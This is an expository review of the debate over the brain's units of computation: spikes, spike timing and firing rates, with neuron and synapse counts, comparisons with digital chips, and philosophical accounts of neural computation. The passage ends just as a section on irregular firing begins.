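# The Computational Units of Brain Function, and Why Neuroscience Has Not Settled Them

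## How neurons signal and what a unit of computation would have to be

In neuroscience, a unit of computation is the kind of event or component whose states and interactions are enough to explain what a brain, or a part of one, computes. Researchers have proposed several candidates, including a single electrical pulse from a nerve cell (a spike), the rate at which a cell sends spikes, the arrival of a spike at the junction between two cells, the branch of a cell that receives incoming signals, the joint activity of a group of cells, and the rhythms that electrodes pick up at the scalp. Each has experimental support, but neuroscientists have not agreed on any of them.

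People who compare brains with computers usually pick one kind of brain event, estimate how many occur per second, and convert the total into machine operations. Carlsmith (2020) reviewed the existing estimates in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* and found that the most common method assigns some unit (a calculation, a few bits, or a brain-specific operation) to each spike that reaches a synapse. Many of the estimates include little justification for this.

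### From one spike to the next

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. Its cell body, the soma, has branches called dendrites, which receive most of the incoming signals, and one long fibre called the axon, which carries signals away and splits at its far end into many terminals. A terminal usually meets a dendrite of another neuron at a synapse, where a very narrow gap separates the two cells. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and chloride ions different on the two sides, so the inside of a resting neuron is roughly 70 millivolts below the outside.

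Suppose neuron A's axon ends on a dendrite of neuron B. When the voltage inside A rises past a threshold, some 15 or 20 millivolts above rest, voltage-sensitive channels in the membrane open and sodium rushes in. The voltage shoots up, then drops back about a millisecond later because the sodium channels close and potassium flows out. This rapid rise and fall is called a spike, or action potential. It is nearly all-or-none, so a stronger input does not make a much bigger spike. Each stretch of axon triggers the next, so the spike reaches the far end at about full size.

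When the spike reaches the terminal, it opens another set of channels, which let calcium in. The calcium can cause small sacs to merge with the membrane and release a chemical, the neurotransmitter, into the gap, but it doesn't always. Carlsmith cites textbook figures for the chance of release at a single site that range from below 10 per cent to above 90, depending on the terminal. Neurotransmitter that crosses the gap binds to receptors on B's dendrite, which opens ion channels there. The resulting current raises B's voltage towards its threshold if the synapse is excitatory, and lowers the voltage or holds it where it is if the synapse is inhibitory.

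A single synapse usually changes the voltage at B's cell body by only a small fraction of the distance to threshold, and the effect fades within tens of milliseconds. B therefore fires only when enough excitation arrives within a short time and inhibition does not cancel it. Modellers often represent a synapse's strength as a single number, the synaptic weight, which changes with the past activity of both cells. If B crosses its threshold, it fires, and the sequence starts again at every synapse along its axon.

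The signal changes form several times as it passes from one neuron to the next. It travels down the axon as an all-or-none pulse, which releases transmitter at the terminal only with some probability. The transmitter causes a graded change in voltage in the dendrite, which can trigger a new pulse. Neurons also signal in other ways. Some pass current directly to each other through channels that join them, and some release chemicals that spread to many cells at once.

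### How many neurons and synapses

The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. It comes from a 2009 study by Suzana Herculano-Houzel's group, which dissolved brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei and counted those that carried a protein typical of neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the figure rests on four male brains, which are only enough to place the average between 73 and 99 billion. Goriely could find only one other whole-brain count, in which Roberto Lent's group used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women. The average was about 67 billion, with a range for the true mean of 61 to 73 billion. The women's brains were lighter, but weight and neuron number showed no clear relation among the five, so the gap between the studies has no good explanation. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion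 neurons*, nevertheless defends the familiar number and stresses how difficult post-mortem work on human brains is.

The disagreement matters little here, since 61 and 99 billion differ by less than a factor of two. The brain has about as many other cells as neurons, most of them supporting cells called glia. *The uniqueness of the human brain* counts 84 billion of these other cells. It also reports that only 16 billion neurons, or 19 per cent, are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain.

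Synapse counts are less certain because synapses are so small that researchers need an electron microscope to count them, so they count a few samples and scale up. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) reports an average of 164 trillion in the neocortex (nearly all of the cortex) of five young men, and *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003) puts the number at about 150 trillion. Divided among 16 billion neurons, either figure gives around 10,000 synapses per neuron. For the whole brain, Carlsmith uses a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, or 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron.

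Direct reconstruction of brain tissue has not much narrowed the range of synapse estimates. Shapson-Coe, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, mapped one cubic millimetre of cortex that surgeons had removed from a patient with epilepsy and found about 150 million synapses. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* reports about 16,000 neurons in the same block, which gives a ratio of about 9,400 synapses per neuron. The ratio is rough because axons and dendrites cross the edges of so small a sample. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* assumes 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre, more than four times as many as the reconstruction found. BioNumbers, an online database of biological quantities, lists 29,800 synapses per neuron in its entry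 *Number of synapses in cortex*, but notes that the cited source does not contain this figure. Complete counts exist only for much smaller brains, such as the fruit fly's, which has 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections according to Scientific American.

The uncertainty about synapses therefore runs to a factor of ten, and it passes straight into any total that someone builds on synaptic events.

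### What the word "unit" runs together

Even a complete count of these parts would not show which of them, or which of their activities, do the computing. Arguments about the question often mix up five things: what carries a signal, what represents the information, what operation is performed, what an experimenter records, and what someone counts to get a total. For example, a nerve cell that serves the skin fires faster as something presses harder on the skin. Its spikes carry the signal to the spinal cord, but the pressure may be represented by the number of spikes per second rather than by any single spike. The next neuron performs an operation on the spikes, perhaps adding them to input from elsewhere and firing if the sum is large enough. This happens in its dendrites and cell body, at moments when it may not be spiking. An experimenter with a fine wire beside the axon records a voltage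 trace, and software picks out the spikes. Someone who wants a total for the whole brain may choose to count the spikes' arrivals at synapses, because estimates for those exist.

Evidence about one of these is often weak evidence about the others. Spikes carry signals over long distances, which is about as well established as anything in neuroscience, but the interesting operations could happen in spikes or between them. A recorded signal can rise and fall with a stimulus without influencing anything. For internal states to count as representations, Piccinini (2021), in *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis*, requires that they vary with something outside and also that they be causally connected to it, be able to occur in its absence, and be able to guide behaviour. Piccinini also holds that a system can compute without representing anything. If so,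 even a full account of what represents what would not settle what computes.

### Why a digital chip has agreed units

The designers of a computer chip fix its units in advance. A transistor's voltage can take any value within its range and drifts a little with temperature, but designers treat a whole band of voltages as the same value. In an example from *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* (Maley, 2023), anything from 4.5 to 5.5 volts is a 1 and anything from −0.5 to 0.5 volts is a 0. A logic gate is a small circuit that combines these values. An AND gate, for example, gives a 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Designers build gates so that an input anywhere inside the band produces a clean output, so an error of a fifth of a volt disappears at the next gate instead of accumulating across millions of them.

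A clock, which is a regular electrical pulse, does something similar for time. The chip's storage elements take in new values only when the clock ticks, so what the voltages do between ticks makes no difference as long as they settle before the next one. Because of these two arrangements, an engineer can explain a calculation in terms of gates without explaining how the gates work. Explaining a gate itself requires describing electric currents, and Maley places that below the level at which one explains the chip as a computer.

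Even so, the chip has no single number of operations per second. van Son (2018), in *Quantifying Resource Use in Computations*, gives figures for a 2007 desktop processor in which one core had about 50 million transistors and a clock that ticked three billion times a second. If every transistor switched at every tick, which never happens, the core would make 1.5 × 10¹⁷ switches per second. If the core completes two instructions per tick, it executes six billion instructions per second. If a third of those are floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as adding or multiplying two numbers stored as digits with an exponent, it performs two billion FLOP/s. That figure may fall almost to zero when the core runs a word processor instead. The same core can therefore be rated at 1.5 × 10¹⁷ switches per second or at two billion FLOP/s, and the first number is 75 million times the second.

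van Son argues that no accepted measure of the resources behind a computation exists, and proposes to add up the information that a device holds at each step. With the rough guess that a transistor and its wiring are worth eight bits, this yields 1.5 × 10¹⁷ bytes per second for the core, a number in yet another unit.

Engineers can work with this spread because they know how the levels fit together. A FLOP consists of simpler logic operations, and gates made of transistors perform those operations, so engineers can convert one count into another for a given program. That conversion requires the design. When Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) studied a simulated microprocessor using standard neuroscience methods instead of its design, they failed to recover its levels of organisation. Nobody has the design of a brain, and brains have no common clock that divides their activity into steps.

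### Three working tests

The mathematical theory of computation does not fill the gap because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains, it deals with computation in the abstract and leaves its relation to physical systems for separate study. Maley compares the situation to asking number theory how many clouds are in the sky. Someone first has to decide what counts as one cloud, and neuroscience has no standard procedure for deciding what counts as one operation. The three tests that follow are only working tools for comparing the candidates.

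A description is sufficient if finer detail would not improve predictions of what happens next. The bits on a chip are sufficient, since a person who knows all the 1s and 0s gains nothing by learning that one of the 1s was at 4.8 volts. A description of every molecule in the brain would trivially be sufficient too, so the goal is to find the coarsest description that still is. How coarse it can be is an open question. *Cellular computation and cognition* argues that neural computation includes biochemical and genetic processes inside the cell. If that is right, a complete list of spikes and synaptic weights would not be sufficient. Papo and Buldú (2025), in *Biological detail and graph structure in network neuroscience*, note that finding meaningful units is hard even within one neuron, whose dendrites may contain several that work independently. The answer also depends on what is being predicted,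 since predicting a particular cell's next spike may need detail that predicting the animal's next movement does not.

A feature passes the test of use if changing only that feature changes what the cells downstream, or the animal, do. This applies a general idea described by Rolls (2021) in *Mind Causality*, that X causes Y if some intervention on X would regularly change Y. Changing only one feature is hard. Silencing a patch of cortex removes its spikes, its firing rates and its share of the EEG (the voltage recorded at the scalp) all at once, so any change in behaviour afterwards is equally good evidence for all three. Rolls regards intervention as necessary but not sufficient for showing a cause. He also requires that cause and effect belong to the same level of explanation and that the cause come first. His levels run from ion channels through single neurons and populations up to behaviour,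 and he takes events at different levels to be the same process under different descriptions. By that stricter standard, an effect on the next cells is better evidence about a neural unit than an effect on behaviour.

A candidate unit passes the counting test if the number of them per second does not depend on who is measuring. Two observers with perfect instruments would agree closely on how many spikes a neuron fired in the last minute, but they could disagree on its firing rate at a given instant, because a rate is an average and each observer has to choose the period to average over. This test matters only to someone who wants a total, because a feature that can't be counted could still explain everything a circuit does.

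Several candidates could pass all three, as bits and instructions both do on a chip.

### Piccinini's account and the dispute over "digital"

The question of units rests on an older question about what makes a physical object a computer. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini has given one of the most developed answers, the mechanistic account of computation. *A Mechanistic Account of Wide Computationalism* breaks it into three conditions. The system must be a mechanism with a function, so that its parts work together to do something and can fail to do it. It must map inputs, and possibly internal states, to outputs according to a rule. And it must do so by manipulating "medium-independent vehicles".

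A vehicle here is the variable or physical state on which the rule operates. It is medium-independent if the rule responds only to certain differences within it, so that another material with the same pattern of differences would work as well. A heart does not qualify, because its job is to move blood and a pattern of differences cannot do that. According to Piccinini, neurons do qualify. *Counting with Cilia* describes the usual application, in which the vehicles are trains of spikes and the computation depends on a property such as their rate. The third condition is close to the test of sufficiency, because it assumes that physical detail stops mattering below some grain.

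Maley thinks Piccinini's account fails. A rotating lawn sprinkler maps water pressure and nozzle position to a jet of water, so it follows a rule in Piccinini's broad sense. If any such mapping between physical quantities counts, far too many things compute. If the rule must instead operate on abstract values like "high" and "low", something has to determine which voltages count as high. A chip's designers decided this, but nobody decided it for the brain, and Maley concludes that the account can call neurons computers only by assuming from the start that they are. This is a fair worry for anyone looking for a unit of computation, though experiments may partly answer it. If the cells that receive a spike respond identically whatever its exact height and width, then all spikes are equivalent in their effect on those cells, without anyone having to stipulate it.

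Whether brains discard detail in this way is also disputed on other grounds. *The Case Against Medium Independence* (2024) argues that a system which ignores most properties of its material never gets the most information processing out of it, and that we should expect brains, which have to economise on energy, to exploit whatever their material offers. The all-or-none spike is partial evidence that brains do discard detail, since an axon evens out small differences in the voltage that sets off the spike. But Carlsmith mentions findings that processes in the axon other than firing or not firing can affect what happens at the synapse.

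In 1958 John von Neumann, one of the designers of the early electronic computers, likened all-or-none spikes to binary digits. Piccinini and Bahar (2013), in *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition*, accept that neural processes are computations in a general sense but deny that they are digital. Digital computation works on strings of digits. A spike train is made of separate, similar events, but the next neuron responds to their frequency or exact timing, and a string of digits has neither property. An observer could divide time into milliseconds and write a 1 or a 0 for each, but the brain has no clock that makes those divisions. Neural computation is not analog on their definition either, because analog computation needs continuous signals and spikes are discrete. They conclude that neural computation is a distinct kind of computation and needs its own mathematics.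 Piccinini later allowed that some neural processes may turn out to be digital or nearly so.

Maley (2018), in *Analog Computation in Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, disputes the definition of "analog" used in this argument. Analog computers often used relays and switches to produce sudden jumps, so continuity cannot be what made them analog. For Maley, they were analog because a physical quantity in the machine rose or fell with the thing it represented. A watch whose hands move in ticks is still an analog watch. By this standard, a firing rate that increases with pressure on the skin is an analog representation, even though it consists of discrete spikes. Piccinini has since said that, given Maley's definition, he agrees with the main conclusion, so the remaining dispute is mostly about how to define "analog".

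Both sides reject the digital picture, which makes the brain's operations harder to count. Digital computation proceeds in countable steps, but a quantity that rises and falls with what it represents has no such steps. It is therefore no clearer how many operations per second a firing rate performs than how many a mercury thermometer performs.

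## Single spikes and their timing

On the most literal view, the brain computes with individual spikes, and the exact time of each one matters. If so, a full record of neural activity would list which neuron fired and when, perhaps to the nearest millisecond, and any coarser record would lose information that other neurons use.

### The spike as a logical statement

McCulloch and Pitts (1943) gave this idea an influential mathematical form in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. At any moment a neuron either fires or does not, just as a proposition is either true or false, so they treated each spike as asserting a proposition. They held that nerve impulses differ only in their "time and place".

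Their theory makes five assumptions. Firing is all-or-none. A fixed number of synapses must be active together to make a neuron fire, regardless of their position on the cell or the cell's previous activity. The only delay that matters is the one at the synapse. A single active inhibitory synapse prevents firing. The wiring never changes. Time then moves in equal steps, each one synaptic delay long. A neuron with two inputs computes AND if it needs both to be active, because it fires only if both fired one step earlier. It computes OR if it needs only one, and an inhibitory input supplies NOT.

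McCulloch and Pitts illustrated this with an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels hot, but it feels cold if it stays. Let H(t) mean that a heat receptor fires at step t, and C(t) that a cold receptor does. Their network follows two rules:

- heat is felt at step t if H(t−1), or if C(t−3) and not C(t−2);
- cold is felt at step t if C(t−2) and C(t−1).

A spike from the cold receptor therefore leads to a feeling of heat if silence follows it and a feeling of cold if another spike follows it. McCulloch and Pitts proved that every network without loops computes some expression of this kind, and that for every expression in a certain class there is a network that computes it. They also proved that changing some of their assumptions would not affect what networks can compute. For example, if inhibition only raises a neuron's threshold, a different network gives the same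 results, though perhaps after a different delay.

They did not take the fixed thresholds and wiring literally. They attributed learning and the after-effects of firing to physical changes in the cells, and said that a fixed network could be logically equivalent to a changing one without being a factual explanation of it. They also believed that inputs add up only if they arrive within a quarter of a millisecond of each other. In many neurons, however, the effect of a synapse lasts for tens of milliseconds, so a spike that arrives five milliseconds late may still add to earlier inputs.

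### What exact timing could carry

Suppose an observer divides a short stretch of a neuron's activity into ten time bins, each of which can hold one spike or none. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible patterns, so identifying one takes 10 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The number of spikes has only 11 possible values, from zero to ten, so it provides at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5, bits. For instance, 252 of the patterns contain exactly five spikes, and an observer who knows only the count cannot tell them apart.

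Both figures are upper limits that assume every case is equally likely, which is far from true of real neurons in one-millisecond bins. If a neuron fires at random ten times a second, ten such bins are usually all empty, so the pattern can carry only about 0.8 bits and the count about 0.5. The limits also depend on the bin width the observer chooses. Cutting each bin into ten smaller ones raises the pattern's maximum from 10 bits to 100 without any change in the neuron.

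A brain may not use these capacities. For it to do so, a neuron would have to produce nearly the same pattern of spikes whenever the same thing happens, and something downstream would have to respond differently to different patterns.

### How precisely a cortical neuron can fire

Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, tested the first condition in slices of rat cortex. They used drugs to block the main synaptic receptors, so that nearly all of a neuron's input came from their electrode, and then injected the same current repeatedly. With a steady current lasting 0.9 seconds, the number of spikes hardly varied, but the standard deviation of their timing across repetitions grew from 0.6 milliseconds for the first spike to 31 milliseconds for the last.

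They then added rapid random fluctuations, similar to the combined effect of many synapses, and repeated them exactly on each trial. This time the spikes lined up across trials from beginning to end. In the best set of trials from each of the ten cells, nearly all spikes fell into clusters with a standard deviation below one millisecond. Slower fluctuations made spike timing less precise.

*Reliability of spike timing is a general property of spiking model neurons* (2003) describes how, under a steady current, each interval between spikes varies a little and the errors add up. A fluctuating current contains sharp upward swings that push the cell over its threshold at definite moments, so the errors are less likely to accumulate.

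The experiment showed that the machinery that generates spikes adds little noise of its own, which removed one reason for ignoring spike timing. It is much weaker evidence that the cortex uses timing. If model neurons generally fire precisely, that precision may simply result from having a threshold. Mainen and Sejnowski also deliberately left out synapses, which add noise, and they acknowledged that their result did not prove that precise timing has any physiological significance.

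### Timing in hearing and touch

The barn owl, which can catch prey in the dark by sound alone, provides much better evidence that the brain uses spike timing. A sound from the owl's right reaches its right ear slightly before its left, and the owl works out the direction partly from this difference. Its brainstem does so with a circuit much like one that Lloyd Jeffress proposed in 1948. Axons carrying signals from the two ears meet at a row of neurons, each of which fires most when spikes from both sides arrive together. The axons act as delay lines, because a spike takes longer to reach some neurons in the row than others. If a sound reaches the right ear 100 microseconds before the left, the spikes coincide at the neuron whose path from the right ear takes 100 microseconds longer than its path from the left. The position of the most active neuron indicates the sound's direction.

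This works only if spikes tend to fall at a particular point in the sound wave's cycle. *Survey of temporal coding of sensory information* (2025) reports that they do so in barn owls up to about 10,000 cycles per second, where each cycle lasts 100 microseconds. A neuron can't fire 10,000 times a second, but it can skip cycles and still fire near the same point in the cycle when it does fire. Averaging the spikes over even a few milliseconds would destroy the information. However, the result of the calculation is a difference in how much each neuron in the row fires, which is closer to a firing rate than to the exact timing it was calculated from.

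In touch, the argument for timing is about speed. People begin to correct their grip about 100 milliseconds after touching an object with an unexpected surface. A nerve fibre that fires 50 times a second produces one spike every 20 milliseconds, and estimating its rate takes at least two spikes. Recordings from single fibres in people's fingertips showed that the order in which different fibres fired their first spikes reliably indicated the direction of a force and the shape of the surface, sooner than the fastest possible rate code could have.

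Later recordings support this. In *Information about Complex Fingertip Parameters in Individual Human Tactile Afferent Neurons*, which covers 92 fibres, precise spike times carried at least 2.2 times as much information about curvature as firing rates. *Human low-threshold mechanoafferent responses to pure changes in friction* reports that fibres marked a sudden change in friction with a single spike, whose delay depended on how sharp the change was. The number of spikes also reflected friction, with fibres firing less while it stayed low.

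An old objection to such codes is that the brain can't measure a spike's delay without knowing when the touch began. Panzeri, Engel and Celotto (2026), in *Contribution of spike timing to the neural code*, reply that the brain can compare spikes with each other. In other proposals, it measures a spike's time against an ongoing brain rhythm. The speed of the grip correction makes it plausible that the brain reads the order of first spikes from the fingertips, but none of this shows that it does.

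### Timing in the cortex

Panzeri and colleagues also reviewed how finely an experimenter must measure cortical spike times to recover all the information they carry about a stimulus. In the areas that first receive signals from the senses, the required precision is 2 to 5 milliseconds for touch, 5 to 10 for hearing, 10 to 100 for vision and smell, and more than 100 for taste. What counts as "exact" timing therefore varies widely between areas, and at 100 milliseconds it is hard to tell apart from a firing rate that changes over time. The best example of fine timing comes from the area that serves a rat's whiskers. Within 30 to 40 milliseconds, neurons there signal which whisker has moved, usually with no more than one spike each, and the time of that spike matters to within about 5 milliseconds.

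In experiments that Panzeri and colleagues describe, researchers trained rats to distinguish simultaneous electrical pulses at two nearby points in the cortex from pulses delivered slightly apart in time. The rats could detect a gap of 1 millisecond in the touch area, 3 in the hearing area and 15 in the visual area. This shows that the rest of the brain can read such small differences, but not that rats rely on them when they feel or hear something. Evidence on whether they do is mixed. When rats judged textures, they did better on trials in which millisecond spike times matched the texture well, and coarse spike counts were a much poorer guide to their choices. Another study of touch found that firing rates over several tens of milliseconds matched the animals' performance better than precise spike times did.

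In *A spatial code for temporal information is necessary for efficient sensory learning*, Bagur, Bourg and colleagues (2025) found that mice did not learn to distinguish patterns of brain activity that differed only in timing. They used light to make neurons with light-sensitive channels fire, and trained the mice to lick for one pattern of activity in the auditory cortex but not for another. When the patterns differed in how much the neurons fired, the mice reached 70 per cent correct after about 70 trials on average. When the patterns differed in which neurons fired, this took about 700 trials. In two other tasks, the patterns differed only in timing. In one, the light pulsed either 4 or 15 times a second but produced the same average firing rate. In the other, the mice had to distinguish stimulation of spot A followed by spot B from the reverse order. No mouse had learned either task after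 2,500 trials.

These patterns lasted for hundreds of milliseconds, so the result does not directly contradict the experiments with rats, but it suggests another way to interpret them. When two groups of neurons fire a few milliseconds apart, one group can affect the other through their connections, and the delay may change which neurons fire next. Bagur and colleagues started their two spots 250 milliseconds apart to limit this interaction. The gaps in the rat experiments were short enough to allow it, so the rats may have noticed a difference in which cells were active. Timing would still have caused that difference, but the brain would have converted the timing into another form almost at once, as in the owl.

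The most direct test would shift spikes by a few milliseconds, without adding or removing any, and look for a change in behaviour. *Task success in trained spiking neural network models* reports such a test in simulated networks, where random shifts of up to 5 milliseconds raised the average error score from 0.28 to 0.40. The same test is hard to do in an animal. Panzeri and colleagues explain that neighbouring neurons often respond at different times, so an experimenter would have to control each cell separately and know when it normally fires. Most of their evidence comes from observing spikes rather than changing them.

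The spike could also be the right unit even if its exact time is unimportant. *Active dendrites enable robust spiking computations despite timing jitter* (Burger, Rule and O'Leary, 2023) presents a model in which each neuron fires at most once per computation, and all that matters is whether a spike arrives within a certain window. Long-lasting voltage events in the dendrites preserve the effect of early inputs until later ones arrive. Without these events, a neuron would need hundreds of inputs to average out timing errors of 10 milliseconds.

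### The effects of a single neuron

*What a single neuron contributes to perception and behaviour* describes experiments on cells that control whiskers. In the facial nucleus, a group of brainstem cells that drives the face muscles, each spike in a cell causes a brief twitch, usually of one whisker, after a fixed delay. In the motor cortex, a spike's effect depends on the other spikes around it, and the influence on movement lasts much longer. A single spike is therefore a natural unit for the facial nucleus cells but not for the motor cortex cells.

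The same researchers looked for effects on sensation. They trained rats to lick when they felt weak electrical pulses in the part of the cortex that serves the whiskers, then mixed in trials in which a fine electrode made just one neuron fire. The rats licked more often on these trials than on trials without stimulation. On average the neuron induced a response in only 5 per cent of trials, and the effect varied greatly between cells. Still, it is surprising that one neuron among the millions in a rat's cortex could make any difference.

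However, the electrode made the neuron fire a short train of spikes, so the result is more about single neurons than single spikes. In a related experiment, mice could detect one spike from each of about 300 neurons, or five spikes from each of about 60, which is roughly 300 spikes in both cases. The estimates are rough, but they fit the idea that the mice were responding to the total number of spikes.

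Doron, von Heimendahl and colleagues (2014), in *Spiking Irregularity and Frequency Modulate the Behavioral Report of Single-Neuron Stimulation*, found that rats were more likely to notice a stimulated neuron when it fired irregularly. For neurons that were probably excitatory, a lower frequency of spikes also made detection easier, the opposite of what a simple rate code would predict. But the rats seemed to combine spikes over a few hundred milliseconds or more, so these results are evidence for sensitivity to spike patterns but not to exact spike times.

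Not every neuron has such an effect. Voigt, Brecht and Houweling (2008) used the same method in the thalamus, which relays whisker signals to the cortex, and found little or no effect from single cells. Borst and Houweling (2018), in *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, concluded that cortical neurons that respond strongly to whisker movement have a larger effect than others. Activity in one cell can also detectably affect its neighbours. *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex* reports that researchers could often use the activity of surrounding cells to identify which of up to ten cells they had stimulated.

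### Signals that a list of spikes leaves out

Some neurons compute without spikes. Rods and cones, the light-sensitive cells of the retina, release transmitter continuously in the dark. Light makes the voltage inside them more negative by an amount that depends on its brightness, which reduces the release. Most of the cells that receive their signals also respond with graded voltages. Spikes become the main signal only in the cells whose axons form the optic nerve, because a graded voltage would fade over that distance. By then the retina has compared the light at neighbouring points, so a record of spikes alone would omit much of the retina's computation.

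The worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, is a more extreme case. It lacks the sodium channels that produce spikes in most animals, and many of its neurons signal with graded voltages, though some fire spikes that depend on calcium. It still finds food and learns from experience. Someone who thinks spikes are the unit can reasonably reply that the claim applies only to neurons that fire them, which include nearly all the neurons of the human cortex. But this concedes that the spike is not the unit for nervous systems in general.

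Perkel and Bullock had already devoted a chapter of *Neural Coding* (1968) to signals other than spikes. They doubted that there was a single neural code to crack, and thought any division of the brain's messages into discrete symbols was arbitrary to some degree.

Many neurons sometimes fire a burst of several spikes within a few milliseconds. A lone spike often fails to release transmitter, so a burst may act as one reliable signal. It is then unclear whether four spikes in a burst count as four units or one.

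Finally, the all-or-none rule doesn't guarantee that every spike has the same shape when it reaches a terminal. A wider spike holds the terminal's calcium channels open for longer, so more calcium enters. At several well-studied synapses, transmitter release rises with roughly the third or fourth power of the calcium that enters, so 10 per cent more calcium means about 33 to 46 per cent more transmitter. In some terminals, repeated firing widens the spikes. Two spikes that reach such a terminal at equally well-defined times can have quite different effects on the next cell, and McCulloch and Pitts's "time and place" does not capture this difference.

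### Applying the three tests

Spikes do well on the counting test if observers agree to count every spike in a burst, but patterns of spikes do not, because their number depends on the width of the time bins used to define them.

Whether the brain uses single spikes and their timing depends on the region. The owl's brainstem clearly uses timing, and the facial nucleus uses single spikes. The rats' ability to detect gaps of a few milliseconds shows that timing in the cortex can affect behaviour, but nobody has shown that most cortical computation depends on it.

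The hardest test is sufficiency, which looks for the coarsest description that still predicts what happens next. Spike times can fail it in two ways. They leave out too much wherever graded voltages or spike shapes affect the next cell, and elsewhere they may include more detail than necessary. Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellar cortex, seem to be an example of the second problem. According to *Cerebellar Purkinje cells control eye movements with a rapid rate code*, their effect on eye movements depends on how fast they fire, regardless of how irregular the spikes are.

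## Firing rates

Theories based on firing rates hold that a neuron's effect on other cells depends on how many spikes it produces per second, and that each spike's exact timing matters little. *Survey of temporal coding of sensory information* calls this view, together with the idea that it matters which neurons are firing, the default assumption in neuroscience and traces it to Hermann von Helmholtz and Edgar Adrian.

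### Adrian's frog muscle

A nerve is a bundle of many axons that normally fire at different moments, so early recordings from whole nerves mixed their signals together. A single fibre produced only a few millionths of a volt, too little for the instruments of the time. *The Birth of Information in the Brain* (Garson, 2015) describes how the solution came from radio. Armies and navies had used vacuum tubes to amplify faint signals during the First World War, and Adrian, a physiologist at Cambridge, had an amplifier built from them. In November 1925, he and Yngve Zotterman connected it to the nerve of a small frog muscle and cut away strips of the muscle until only one sense organ was left. The erratic trace became a regular series of identical waves, each a single spike in one fibre. They published the result in 1926.

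When they stretched the muscle further, the spikes stayed the same size but came more often. According to Adrian's Nobel lecture, *The Activity of the Nerve Fibres* (1932), the firing rate began at about 10 per second and rose to 50 or more, depending on how far and how quickly the muscle was stretched. Fibres that carry commands to muscles similarly fired 5 to 10 times a second at the start of a contraction and 40 or 50 times at its height, and more fibres became active as the force grew.

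Garson shows that at about this time Adrian began to describe nerves as carrying "messages" and "information", and compared the messages to "a succession of dots in the Morse Code". Since every spike in a fibre was the same, Adrian reasoned, the message could vary only in the frequency of the spikes and in how long the firing lasted. This overlooks the pattern of gaps between spikes. Adrian did recognize that a short burst of firing leaves little opportunity to signal by frequency, but thought the body overcomes this limit because a stimulus usually affects many fibres at once.

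*Survey of temporal coding* points out that a stronger input to almost any neuron raises its firing rate and also makes its first spike come sooner. So when an experimenter finds that the rate varies with the stimulus, the delay before the first spike often does too, and the recording alone can't show which of them the next cell uses.

### Three averages with the same name

Brette (2015), in *Philosophy of the Spike*, distinguishes three quantities that neuroscientists call the firing rate:

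- **Over time:** r = n / T, where n is the number of spikes that one neuron fires in T seconds.
- **Over trials:** r(t) = n / (K × Δt), where n is the number of spikes that one neuron fires between t and t + Δt, added up over K repetitions of the same stimulus.
- **Over neurons:** r(t) = n / (N × Δt), where n is the number of spikes that N neurons fire between t and t + Δt on a single occasion.

Strictly, each is defined by what the fraction approaches as the time, the trials or the neurons become infinitely many. Real measurements are estimates.

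Suppose an experimenter taps a rat's whisker 100 times, and a neuron fires once within a certain 10-millisecond period after 40 of the taps. The average over trials is 40 / (100 × 0.01), or 40 spikes per second. But the cells that receive the neuron's signals have to respond to each tap as it happens, based on one spike or none. The brain therefore has no access to the average over trials, which Brette thinks may be the most common meaning of "firing rate".

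A downstream cell can average spikes over time, but only by waiting for enough of them to arrive. It can average over neurons much faster if many of its input cells carry the same signal. In practice it does some of both, because its voltage reflects roughly how many spikes have arrived across all its synapses in the last few tens of milliseconds.

### Reading a rate in a tenth of a second

How good such an average can be depends on how irregularly the neurons fire. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks* describes cortical activity as similar to a Poisson process, in which the chance of a spike in the next moment doesn't depend on when earlier spikes occurred. If the rate is r, the probability of exactly n spikes in T seconds is

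P(n) = (rT)ⁿ e^(−rT) / n!

If a neuron fires at a rate r of 5 spikes per second, a downstream cell that has a time T of 100 milliseconds to estimate that rate will receive 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 spikes on average. Assuming the spike count follows a Poisson distribution, there is a 61 per cent chance of no spikes, a 30 per cent chance of one and a 9 per cent chance of more. Dividing the count by the time gives an estimate of 0, 10, or at least 20 spikes per second, but never the correct 5. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the standard deviation of the estimate is √(r/T) = √50, or about 7 spikes per second, which is larger than the rate itself.

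With 100 independent neurons firing at the same rate, the downstream cell receives 50 spikes on average, give or take 7. The error in the estimated rate is now √(r/(NT)), or about 0.7 spikes per second. Getting an estimate this good from one neuron would take ten seconds. A theory in which the brain reads rates quickly is therefore about groups of neurons, even if it describes the rate as a property of each neuron.

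The improvement depends on the neurons being independent. If the spike counts of every pair have a correlation c, the error of a simple average becomes

√( (r/T) × [1/N + (1 − 1/N) × c] )

As N grows, the first term in the square brackets approaches zero and the second approaches c. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 neurons give an error of 2.3 spikes per second and a million neurons give 2.2, no better than ten independent neurons. *Assessing the Impact of Single-Cell Stimulation on Local Networks* (Knauer and Stüttgen, 2019) mentions theoretical work in which the information from a group of neurons stops growing at fairly small group sizes for this reason.

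Some of the variation in real brains is shared among neurons. Brette describes recordings from the visual cortex in which a neuron responded differently each time the same stimulus appeared, but much of the difference could be predicted from what other neurons were doing on that trial. Averaging across neurons cannot remove this shared variation. It may not be noise, since it could reflect how alert the animal is or what it expects to see.

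### The dispute over irregular firing

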